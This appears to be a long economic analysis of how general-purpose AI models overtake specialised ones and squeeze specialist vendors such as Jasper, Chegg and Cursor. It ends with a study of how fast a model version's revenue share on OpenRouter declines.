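In May 2023, Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a general model it had trained further on medical questions, had answered 86.5% of MedQA correctly. MedQA has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4, given five sample questions and no other help, scored 81.4%.

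Six months later, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

1. For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a training set.
2. GPT-4 sees those five with step-by-step explanations that it wrote itself. The program has already thrown out any explanation that led to a wrong answer.
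3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt, a method for prompting GPT-4, doesn't need input from doctors. GPT-4 using Medprompt had an error rate of 9.8%, compared with 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2, and it did slightly better on questions the team had held back until the end than on those used to develop the method. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored three percentage points higher with its own explanations than with explanations that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

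GPT-4 needed Medprompt's careful prompting to overtake the specialised Med-PaLM 2. With simple prompts, it lost to Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical tests, tied on one, and won the other by a tenth of a point. Nori and colleagues work for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. They warn that GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions in training and that exams are a poor stand-in for medical practice.

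The advantage from scaffolding was also short-lived. The follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did better than GPT-4 with Medprompt without using any of these techniques. o1-preview came out ten months after Medprompt, close to solresol's guess that a scaffolding lead lasts nine months.

Something similar happened in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold. Both worked from the problems in ordinary English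 and finished within the contestants' time limit.

| Field | Specialised system | General model that overtook it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | none |
| Medicine | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5%, May 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, 90.2%, November 2023 | 6 months |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 of 42, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, 35 of 42, July 2025 | 12 months |

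The mathematics comparison is the loosest of the three. The two exams had different problems, the public could not yet use either of the 2025 models, and Google had given its model extra practice on proofs and a collection of good solutions. All three cases are also famous partly because the general model won, so Marlow can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

### Where specialised models still win

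Comparisons from 2026 cover more models, and general models did better in most of these comparisons. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested scientific reasoning on text and images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, against 25.0% for the four science-specialised ones. The general models may have been larger or newer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of specialised training, because both models it compares are from the Llama 3.1 8B family. The version with extra medical training understood medical jargon less well than the ordinary one and was more overconfident about it. The extra training seems to have made the model rely too heavily on the parts of the network that respond to jargon, without adding much knowledge. This result covers only one small model in one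 field, but it gives firms reason to doubt that training a model on more legal text will necessarily make it better at legal work.

Results in law are mixed. In *LexRubric* (2026), which grades open-ended answers to Chinese legal tasks, general frontier models beat most legal models. The exception was LegalOne-8B, which scored 65% and beat several general models despite having only 8 billion parameters. Its developers report in *LegalOne* (2026) that it surpassed the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max on several measures. They left older legal models out of their comparison because those models lagged so far behind general ones.

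Specialised models can outperform general ones in medicine too. *MEDSYN* (2026) tested models on diagnosing complicated cases in eight specialties. In heart and lung medicine, the medical models got 64% right, compared with 60% for closed general models and 46% for open general models with ten times as many parameters. The paper suggests that training on material such as heart traces helped more than size did. But the closed models performed most evenly across the eight specialties.

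Specialised training therefore seems most worthwhile for small models and narrow tasks. LegalOne-8B could run on a law firm's own office computer with a good graphics card. Most of its ability came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, which its developers used as a starting point. A firm that builds on open models in this way can repeat its specialised training on each new one instead of competing with it.

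To estimate roughly how long such a lead lasts, suppose specialised training makes a model as good at contracts as a general model that scores seven points higher on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so if the specialised model started from a frontier model, new general models would catch up in about six months. If it started from an open-weight model, it would have no lead, because open-weight models trailed the frontier by about eight points in early 2026. Specialised training can be worth far more than seven points on a very narrow task, as with the name-finder, and then the lead lasts longer.

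### What a buyer will still pay for

Even a specialist that stays ahead may lose most of its revenue when a platform includes a similar feature. Suppose that a lawyer values Marlow's tool at $20 a month. The assistant she already subscribes to then adds contract review, which she finds clumsier and values at $14. The feature costs her nothing extra. If Marlow charges a price *p*, she will keep paying only if

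20 − p ≥ 14

so Marlow can charge at most $6. Its product is still the better one, but she was paying for all of its usefulness before and now pays only for the difference.

The ceiling doesn't move if a new model makes both tools $5 more useful to her. If the assistant's value to her rises to $17 and Marlow's product doesn't improve, the ceiling drops to $3. If Marlow also spends $8 a month per customer on tokens and support, it can't serve her at a profit, even though she prefers its product.

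However, Marlow's best choice depends on how its buyers differ. It might have 1,000 customers who all value its tool at $20. Of these, 600 might value the included version at $14, while the other 400, who handle unusual contracts, value it at $2.

| Marlow's price | Customers who stay | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20, before the feature | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| $6 | 1,000 | $6,000 |
| $18 | 400 | $7,200 |

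Marlow's best option is to keep its price high and lose most of its customers. It then seems to be moving upmarket by choice, but it has lost almost two thirds of its revenue. Jasper's history looks very similar.

### Questions about documents

In early 2023 many small firms, such as ChatPDF and AskYourPDF, began selling tools that answered questions about an uploaded document. The software split the document into passages, picked the ones closest in meaning to the question, and sent them to a language model, often one of OpenAI's.

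In late October 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, upload PDFs directly. On 6 November it announced a model that could read about 300 pages at once and a ready-made document search for developers. These made software that picked out passages from documents much less valuable. In May 2024 OpenAI extended file uploads to free users.

The whole sequence took little more than a year. It is harder to say how much money anyone lost, because the firms are private and some stayed in business. They might have struggled anyway, since the tool was so easy to build that dozens of near-identical versions were competing on price before OpenAI acted.

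### Jasper

Jasper sold software that wrote marketing copy from templates, using OpenAI's models. Contrary Research puts its annual recurring revenue at $42.5 million for 2021. McKay reports in *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows* that this revenue reached $80 million in 2022. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion that year.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, the AI writing company Jasper had cut staff, lowered its internal valuation by 20%, and replaced its chief executive with a former president of Dropbox. The research firm Sacra, in *AI writing goes enterprise*, estimates that revenue from individuals and small businesses stalled or fell at Jasper and its competitor Copy.ai as customers replaced subscriptions of about $50 a month with free ChatGPT or the $20 version. McKay says most Jasper customers paid more, $80 a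 month. At either price, ChatGPT was far cheaper and could do many other things.

Besides ChatGPT, Jasper faced many copycat writing tools and the AI writing features inside Word, Google Docs, Notion and Grammarly, according to Sacra. Each of those features is a small example of the price ceiling, because a marketer with a Word subscription gets the included version without opening another program. The copycats were possible because anyone could rent the model that Jasper used. These rival explanations are therefore also cases of diffusion, and they suggest that Jasper would have had trouble even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

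Jasper survived by moving from small customers to large ones. EMARKETER's *What should marketers know about Jasper?* quotes a post in which co-founder Dave Rogenmoser said the company had moved from a writing assistant to a tool for whole marketing teams. MarketScale reports that it was still hiring senior executives in 2026. Published estimates of its later revenue contradict each other, so outsiders cannot tell whether the large customers made up for the loss of the small ones.

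### Chegg

Chegg sold students answers to homework problems for roughly $20 a month. Its share price twice fell by about half in a single day. The better-known fall, of 48%, came in May 2023, after the company warned that ChatGPT was hurting growth in new customers. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, later called himself a "poster child" for the disruption (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*).

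The other fall, of 48.8%, came on 2 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT existed. Rosensweig blamed a slowdown in education caused by the pandemic, and On EdTech (2021) reported that American undergraduate enrolment had dropped 3.2% that autumn. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Glancy Law, shareholders who sued the company argued instead that remote teaching during the pandemic had temporarily increased Chegg's growth, and that this growth was bound to end when students went back to campus.

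Publishers Weekly reports that Chegg's revenue for the first quarter of 2023 was $187.6 million, down 7% on the year before, and that Rosensweig told investors ChatGPT had no noticeable effect on new customers until March. A slump that had already begun in 2021 probably explains most of that 7%.

A drop of a few per cent in student numbers can't explain Chegg's later decline. In October 2025 the company cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $46.5 million, 40% lower than a year earlier, and its homework revenue fell from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Its other business, which teaches job skills, shrank by only 6%.

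In a statement reported in Reuters' *Chegg to lay off 45% of workforce as AI disruption hits business* (2025), Chegg attributes its decline to students using AI tools and to Google sending fewer visitors to publishers' sites. Google's search page now often answers the question itself, so students never reach the site that sells the answer. The second cause is therefore also an example of a platform adding a specialist's feature to its own product. Chegg's figures don't separate the effects of the two causes.

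Chegg tried to use the same technology. In spring 2023 it announced CheggMate, an assistant built with OpenAI, and it had a large library of checked answers to train it on. Lutz notes that the strategy relied on this library, but the decline continued. Whether such data can protect a firm at all is a separate question.

Chegg declined more slowly than AI capabilities spread. A free chatbot could answer many of Chegg's questions by the end of 2022, yet the homework business still earned $60 million in a quarter almost three years later. Some education companies have grown despite cheap general tools. Daily users of the language-learning app Duolingo rose 29% to 64.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose 13.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Students can get homework answers anywhere, but Duolingo's users mostly need a reason to keep practising.

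### Cursor

Cursor is the hardest case to interpret because its business kept growing. Anysphere released it in March 2023 as a code editor that could predict how a programmer would finish a line. It ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor. *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $500 million in May 2025, $1 billion in October and $2 billion in February 2026.

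Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Cursor, an Anthropic customer, helped people write code, while Claude Code wrote the code itself from an instruction. By the beginning of 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue had overtaken Cursor's and reached $2.5 billion.

Anthropic also had a cost advantage, because Cursor had to pay list prices for models that Anthropic could run at cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays a Forbes report that the heaviest users of a $200 monthly plan could use up to about $5,000 of computing. A competitor that matched the plan's price but had to buy that usage for $5,000 would lose $4,800 a month on each such customer. Few subscribers use that much, but Cursor's consumer plans did lose money, and one of its backers told Garfinkle that selling at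 a loss "isn't a business."

Cursor responded by charging for usage. For one consultancy with 800 users, the annual bill had been around $200,000 until May 2026. At renewal, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million and settled for $250,000, according to The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness*. The drug company Sanofi faced a bill about five times higher, and its chief digital officer said he got a better deal with Claude Code.

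The squeeze from suppliers is probably the main cause of Cursor's difficulties, and a change in how programmers work made it worse. Oskar Schulz, Cursor's president, conceded that a code editor is the wrong form for a world in which people produce ten times as much code, a problem Cursor would have faced whoever supplied its models. But Cursor had offered agents since 2024, before Claude Code appeared, and by March 2026 it said that 95% of its users used them. Cursor's price rises also drove Sanofi away, but prices rose partly because of what the suppliers charged.

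Cursor also trained its own model, Composer, so that it would depend less on its suppliers. The training took more computing power than Cursor had, and in April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX obtained an option to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work. The purchase closed on 14 August. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* explains that SpaceX wanted a coding product with business customers, and Cursor wanted SpaceX's chips.

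SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor was hardly a rescue, since the price was twice what investors had said the company was worth nine months earlier. Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue in the 48 days between the closing and 30 September. That is an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, more than double the figure for February. SpaceX's accounts list $42.5 billion as the price of the company and another $23.4 billion for share awards to employees who stay, so more than a third of the total cost was for the future work of its staff.

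Two weeks after the sale, on 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives contract compliance as the reason, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. It does not mention competition, though OpenAI sells a competing coding agent. OpenAI has reportedly extended the deadline without setting a new one. Anthropic had similarly cut off the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy it.

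SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it keeps the agent software that made it popular. Users can still choose models from Anthropic and Google, but many developers had picked Cursor because it was independent of the companies whose models it offered. It kept its customers and revenue but lost that independence. A firm like Marlow, with a hundredth of the revenue or less, would probably find no buyer at that price.

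### Amazon and Google as precedents

Software companies have faced this problem for decades, and economists have studied it on older platforms. *Competing with Complementors* (Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, 2018) examined Amazon, which competes with outside sellers on its own marketplace. Amazon was more likely to start selling a product when outside sellers were doing well with it, and less likely when the product took a lot of work to sell. After Amazon entered, the affected sellers made less effort to grow on the site, while shoppers paid less for shipping and bought more.

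*Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen Wen and Feng Zhu, 2019) examines Android apps whose developers had reason to expect competition from Google. The developers updated the threatened apps less often, moved their effort to other apps, and raised the threatened apps' prices. The price increases match the arithmetic for Marlow's 1,000 customers, in which the firm gives up on ordinary buyers and charges loyal ones more.

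But a platform's entry can also help the developers it competes with. When Google launched Google Photos in 2015, developers of competing photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than developers of similar apps that the launch did not affect. Jens Foerderer, Thomas Kude and colleagues (2018), who measured this in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, think the launch drew attention to photo apps in general. The larger developers gained most. ChatGPT probably also drew attention to AI writing tools in 2023, but most of that attention seems to have gone to free ones.

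Like Amazon, a model developer can see which uses of its service are growing. But it differs in that every customer's product depends on its model, so it controls their costs as well as competing for their buyers. Amazon tends to avoid products that take a lot of effort to sell, which is some reassurance for Marlow because lawyers take a long time to win over.

### The fall in software shares

Investors applied the same reasoning to the whole software industry in early 2026. At the end of January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks on a user's computer. One reviewed contracts against a company's own negotiating rules. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and software, fell by about 16%, and shares in RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell by about 14%. In about a week, the software and services companies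 in the S&P 500 lost more than $800 billion in market value.

The plug-in consisted mainly of written instructions that anyone could read. It can't have taken a noticeable number of customers from Thomson Reuters in two working days. The fall reflected a change in investors' expectations, and perhaps the fact that software shares had been expensive for years. The worry lasted beyond the first week. In a 25 March headline, Fortune described Wall Street as "convinced AI will kill SaaS" (software rented by subscription) and added that history and economics suggested otherwise.

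Some companies recovered part of their losses when their results held up. Nolan (2026) reports that Asana, which makes software for managing work, had lost about half its market value since the AI boom began. On 28 May it announced better results than expected and the purchase of Stack AI, a tool for building AI agents, and its shares rose more than 13%. That made up only a small part of the loss, since a share that falls from $100 to $50 and then gains 13% is worth $56.50.

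Share prices, especially one company's on a single day, are weak evidence of how far general-purpose tools have absorbed specialised products. A price can halve because investors expect lower profits in ten years, even while customers keep renewing. Chegg's share price halved in a day in 2023, but its homework revenue did not halve within a single year until 2026. Investors were right about Chegg, but they had been equally alarmed in 2021 for a different reason.

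### Why vendors say a feature is not a product

Software firms have a standard answer to all this, which is that a feature is not a complete product. Jasper's executives make it in MarketScale, where they say that marketing departments want a platform that has already absorbed the lessons of running and governing AI, so that staff don't have to. LegalOn's list of what it adds to a bare model makes the same point for contract review. A company that buys software also buys permissions, records of who approved what, connections to its other systems, and someone to telephone when it breaks. (Switching costs protect the vendor too.)

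The vendor and outsiders disagree about the gap that sets the price ceiling. The vendor thinks the included version is worth $2 to a serious buyer, while outsiders assume $14. Who is right depends on the buyer. A freelancer who used Jasper to write product descriptions needed only the writing feature, not approval records, so ChatGPT replaced it. A bank's marketing department may need more than the writing feature.

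Some of the evidence supports the vendors. All six developers and founders Garfinkle spoke to used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other tools, so they must have found something in each that the others lacked. General models also do better on tests than in practice. In *LexRubric*, most strong models scored higher on law-exam questions than on advising a client, which is closer to what a law firm sells.

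Platforms keep expanding after their first version. Anthropic started with a model, then sold a coding agent, then an office assistant, and then plug-ins for particular professions. Each step added something that vendors had listed as part of a complete product. Vendors may be right at any given time that general tools lack some of these parts, but the missing parts make up less of the product each year.

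The Next Web describes companies moving to free, open-source programs that coordinate AI models and send each job to the cheapest one that can do it. Some of these companies claim to have cut costs by 97%. If this shift continues, the software around the model could matter a great deal and still earn its makers very little.

Marlow could test this by replacing its product with the general assistant for a few customers, spending an afternoon helping them write down their negotiating rules, and seeing which parts of the product they asked to have back. If they asked only for better flags, the next general model would probably supply them. If they asked for the approval records or the lawyer who answers the phone, that would be a better sign for Marlow, because a general model is less likely to replace those.

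## How fast a model's revenue share falls as rivals improve

The model developers that supply Marlow face a problem similar to its own. Soon after one releases the best model, a rival releases a better one, and customers can leave. Using weekly data from the OpenRouter marketplace, Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within about twelve weeks and about 96% within a year.

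One analysis treats a model version as capital that never wears out. Almost all the revenue a version loses must therefore go to other models, including newer ones from its own developer.

### What they measured

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens that each model handles. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly history from 437 archived copies of its pages, and took the last 22 weeks from its official data feed. They then matched the model names with prices and test results from Artificial Analysis. This gave them 358 versions from 41 developers, over 138 weeks from February 2024 to October 2026. A version's weekly revenue is

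revenue = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

and its revenue share is that amount divided by the revenue of all paid versions. They left out free versions, which earn nothing.

Artificial Analysis has rescaled its index several times, so Zhang and colleagues built their own capability scale from the underlying test results. On this scale, the May 2024 release of GPT-4o scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread among the models on sale.

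A version counts as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of versions on sale when it launched. Customers take a few weeks to try a new model, so the measurement starts four weeks after launch.

### How fast the share falls

The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. Versions below the frontier lost share almost as fast, and all versions together took thirteen weeks to lose half.

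Economists often express such declines in log points, because yearly rates can then be added up. After a fall of x log points, a share is e^(−x) of what it was. Zhang and colleagues' central estimate is a fall of 3.2 log points a year, which leaves 4% of the original share after one year. Their other methods give falls of 2.4 to 3.6 log points, which leave 9% to 3%. The lowest estimates cover only versions still on sale after a year, so they exclude those that developers had already withdrawn.

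GPT-4o reached 18% of revenue, then lost share in steps as new rivals appeared. A year after launch, it had less than 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell much more suddenly. It was over 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, but four weeks after Anthropic released the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February, it had fallen by three-quarters.

Developers usually keep selling a version long after most of its customers have gone. They announce its retirement after a median of eleven months. By then, its share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

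### Who takes the lost share

To work out where lost revenue share goes, Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline model versions that are at least 26 weeks old and whose prices have not changed. They assume that buyers like these versions as much as they did the week before, so any fall in the group's combined share must come from stronger competition. They can then divide each version's loss among the products that gained.

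The first column below assumes that a new model draws customers from every other model in proportion to that model's share. The second allows customers to move more readily between versions from the same developer. Both cover the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year.

| Who gained the lost share | Proportional switching | Easier switching within a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Newer versions from rivals | 84% | 79% |
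| Newer versions from the same developer | 14% | 36% |
| Free, small and unmatched models | 6% | 5% |

The columns total more than 100% because the versions also won back a little share for other reasons. Price cuts on older versions took almost no share.

Older models also lose share within individual applications. Developers of 277 applications that use OpenRouter replaced older model versions with newer ones at about the marketplace-wide rate. The applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest.

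How much of the decline is due to rivals rather than successors is less certain than the overall decline. The rivals' part drops to 53% if the fixed point is versions at least a year old, and is 68% with a different definition of the frontier.

Individual losses are also hard to link to particular releases. A version's share fell by an average of 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, and by 21% in the few four-week periods without such a release. The four leading versions that Zhang and colleagues examined each faced 48 to 74 comparable releases, so their customers were nearly always still reacting to an earlier one.

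Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues examined model use in the twenty days before and after several launches in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other developers' models hardly changed. The same happened with Claude 4 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seemed to bring in new use without taking much from other models.

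Twenty days is too short to see customers drift slowly to a rival, so these cases don't contradict the table. But they make the 36% figure for a developer's own successors more believable than the 14% figure.

### The formula for the loss

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard model of how buyers choose. Each version has a level of appeal, which rises with its capability and falls with its price:

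appeal = e^(θ × capability − λ × log(price) + other features)

θ (theta) is how sensitive buyers are to capability, and λ (lambda) is how sensitive they are to price. A model's share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale. θ is estimated at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another, and otherwise the same, would have about fifteen times its share (e^2.74).

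After release, a version's capability is fixed and its price rarely changes, so its appeal stays the same. The total keeps growing as other developers release better models. An improvement to a model that half the market uses adds far more to the total than the same improvement to a model that hardly anyone uses. The version therefore loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability times the share-weighted capability growth of its alternatives:

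rate of loss = θ × (s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + ...)

where s is each alternative's share and g is its growth in capability.

Suppose that a version has 20% of the market, one rival has 50%, and others have the remaining 30%. The rival improves by 0.2 standard deviations and the others by 0.1, while the version stays the same. The rivals' share-weighted improvement is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. Multiplying this by 2.74 gives a loss of 0.36 log points, so the version's share falls from 20% to about 14%.

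If all the alternatives improve at the same rate g, the formula becomes θ × (1 − s) × g, where s is the version's own share. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and frontier versions had an average share of 1.6% in their first year, so

2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year

which is a loss of 94%. The accounting of who gained share, which uses neither the 2.74 nor the 1.03, gives 2.56 log points, or 92%.

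The same formula gives a rough estimate for a developer that stopped releasing models. With 27% of the market, it would lose 2.07 log points in a year, or 87% of its share. If every closed developer stopped at once, Zhang and colleagues calculate that each would still lose about 41% a year to open-weight models. The second figure is less reliable because it uses the share of free, small and unmatched models as a proxy for open-weight ones, while many popular open-weight models are counted among the rivals.

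### Differences between uses

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and buyers care about capability much more in some than in others. A mistake is only mildly annoying in a trivia app but can ruin hours of work when a coding agent makes it. If the formula is right, model versions should lose share faster in the uses where buyers care more about capability. The table shows six of the uses, with shares measured in tokens.

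| Use | Part of classified tokens | Sensitivity to capability | Measured half-life | Half-life from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.03 | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 1.73 | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.20 | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.51 | 22 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.23 | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.83 | no decline | 22 weeks |

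The headline half-life of twelve weeks therefore mostly reflects programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic. A model keeps its share of legal work more than twice as long as its share of programming. In role-play, the half-life is about seven months.

Across all twelve uses, the measured rates are on average 0.96 times the predicted ones, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.10. The formula fails for translation, where frontier versions were still gaining users for most of their first year. In 2026, 12% of translation tokens went to versions more than a year old, compared with 0.2% in programming. OpenRouter users also tend to choose cheap models for translation. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 the models used for translation had the lowest average capability of any use and an average price of $0.17 per million input tokens. Once a model translates well enough,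 users have little reason to switch to a better one.

The close match depends on which data are used to estimate buyers' sensitivity to capability. The table uses estimates from data up to May 2025, while OpenRouter's records still listed every model in each use. Estimates from the whole period are much lower, at 1.93 for programming and 0.39 for legal work. With 0.39, the formula would give legal models a half-life of nearly two years, compared with the measured 22 weeks. Zhang and colleagues prefer the earlier estimates because the later records list only the fifty largest models per use, which leaves out the models that failed. That is a good reason, and the formula also did well for versions released after May 2025. But buyers seem to have become somewhat less sensitive to capability since then, even in the data for the whole marketplace.

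### Why revenue fell much less than share

On OpenRouter, paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose most of its share and still earn nearly as much as it did at the start. Suppose a version starts with 10% of a market worth $1 million a week, which earns it $100,000 a week. A year later its share is only 0.77%, but the market is worth $12 million a week, so it earns about $92,000 a week.

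Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median was earning only 8% less than it had four weeks after launch. This figure excludes versions withdrawn earlier, and under another definition of the frontier the drop is 39%.

OpenRouter grew unusually fast. OpenAI's total revenue was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four-and-a-half-fold. In a market growing at those rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. That range is probably a better guide for a large developer, which makes most of its sales outside OpenRouter.

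A model version has to earn its revenue early. At the growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version's lifetime revenue, discounted at 10% a year, is only 0.53 to 0.65 times its annualised revenue four weeks after launch. A version bringing in $1 billion a year at that point would therefore earn about $530 million to $650 million in total. If running the model takes 40% of that, about $320 million to $390 million remains to pay for developing it. Frontier training runs cost from about $100 million to $1 billion.

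### Buyers who switch more slowly

These rates are for customers who can change models by editing one line of text. Even they need time to test a new model on their own work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers make half of their eventual move to a new set of models in about five and a half weeks.

Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service up to June 2025. More than half of these companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. These companies can switch quickly when a better model is easy to adopt. The share using the older leading models dropped steeply as soon as GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. But GPT-4o replaced other OpenAI models, so this doesn't show how fast companies would leave for a rival.

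Scientists switch models much more slowly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through about 108,000 papers that cite them, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after four years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. A model's lifespan, the time its yearly use stays above half of its peak, was 23% shorter with each later release year.

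Some of this delay is due to publishing, because a paper may appear a year or more after its authors chose a model. The data also stop at the end of 2025, so a model released in 2023 had no chance to show a peak in its fourth year. That may exaggerate the shortening, although Trišović found the same pattern after excluding models that were too new. A researcher who has classified 50,000 documents with one model also has a good reason not to change halfway through. (Other reasons for staying come up in the section on switching costs.)

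### Whether the price estimates weaken the result

Zhang and colleagues estimate buyers' sensitivity to price at 0.69, which is suspiciously low. It implies that a developer who raised the price of a typical version by 10% would lose only about 7% of that version's use, so its revenue would rise by about 2% while its running costs fell. Every developer would then have a reason to keep raising prices, but developers don't keep raising them.

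Developers rarely change the price of a version already on sale, so the estimate mostly compares different models. A more expensive model may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. Lisk (2026) had the same problem in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* and could get an estimate only by grouping each provider's models together.

Zhang and colleagues hoped to use DeepSeek's very cheap models of January 2025 as a natural experiment to estimate price sensitivity. But the same method gave similar answers in nearly all of the 26 eight-week periods they tried, including periods with no comparable shock. They concluded that the method was only measuring the ordinary difference between cheap and expensive models. Other approaches gave higher estimates of price sensitivity, from 0.87 to about 2.

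This affects the formula but not the measured loss of share, which comes directly from tokens and list prices. More capable models usually cost more, so if price puts buyers off more than the estimate assumes, capability must attract them more strongly to explain the same shares. In Zhang and colleagues' alternative estimates, θ rises by about 1.5 for each increase of 1 in λ. Extending that pattern gives the following rough results.

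| Source of the price estimate | Sensitivity to price (λ) | Implied sensitivity to capability (θ) | Predicted loss, log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of different models | 0.69 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Developers' changes to their own prices | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Profit margins, each version priced separately | 1.39 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Profit margins, all of a developer's versions priced together | 1.87 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

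The measured range is 2.4 to 3.6, so the formula fits if price sensitivity is below about 1.2. If price sensitivity is higher, the formula predicts too fast a decline.

Other evidence favours the lower price sensitivities, in the top two rows of the table. Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They estimated a sensitivity of 0.55 when ignoring differences between models, and about 1.1 when comparing prices for the same model on the same day. Buyers should switch more readily between two hosts of one model than between two different models, so 1.1 is probably near the upper limit for the sensitivity the formula needs. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that demand responded only weakly to price overall, although hobbyists were much more sensitive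 than companies with critical tasks.

Unless that evidence is badly wrong, the formula can still be used to estimate the rate despite the price problem. Its agreement with the measurements to within a tenth was partly luck, though.

### Versions and know-how

A developer that loses 96% of a version's share in a year loses less of its overall position, because its training data, methods, computing systems and staff's experience go into the next version. Zhang and colleagues call this carried-over ability "developer capability" and estimate its rate of loss separately.

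Among 22 developers, there were 47 monthly jumps in which a developer's own release lifted it by at least 0.15 standard deviations relative to the average of the five leading developers. The average lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the jump, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. The preferred estimate is that know-how is lost at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39% to 50%, compared with 96% for a single version. That gives know-how a half-life of twelve to seventeen months.

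The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 0.17 to 1.42 log points on one measure. The fall from 0.51 to 0.20 alone would be a loss of about 61%. Even at the fast end of the interval, know-how would last more than twice as long as a version. The extra revenue after a jump did not measurably decline within the year, though that estimate is also imprecise.

Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although each of its models gained and lost revenue share within months. It typically released a frontier model one week after a rival did. Its lead was less secure in tokens, as Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first at some point in 2025.

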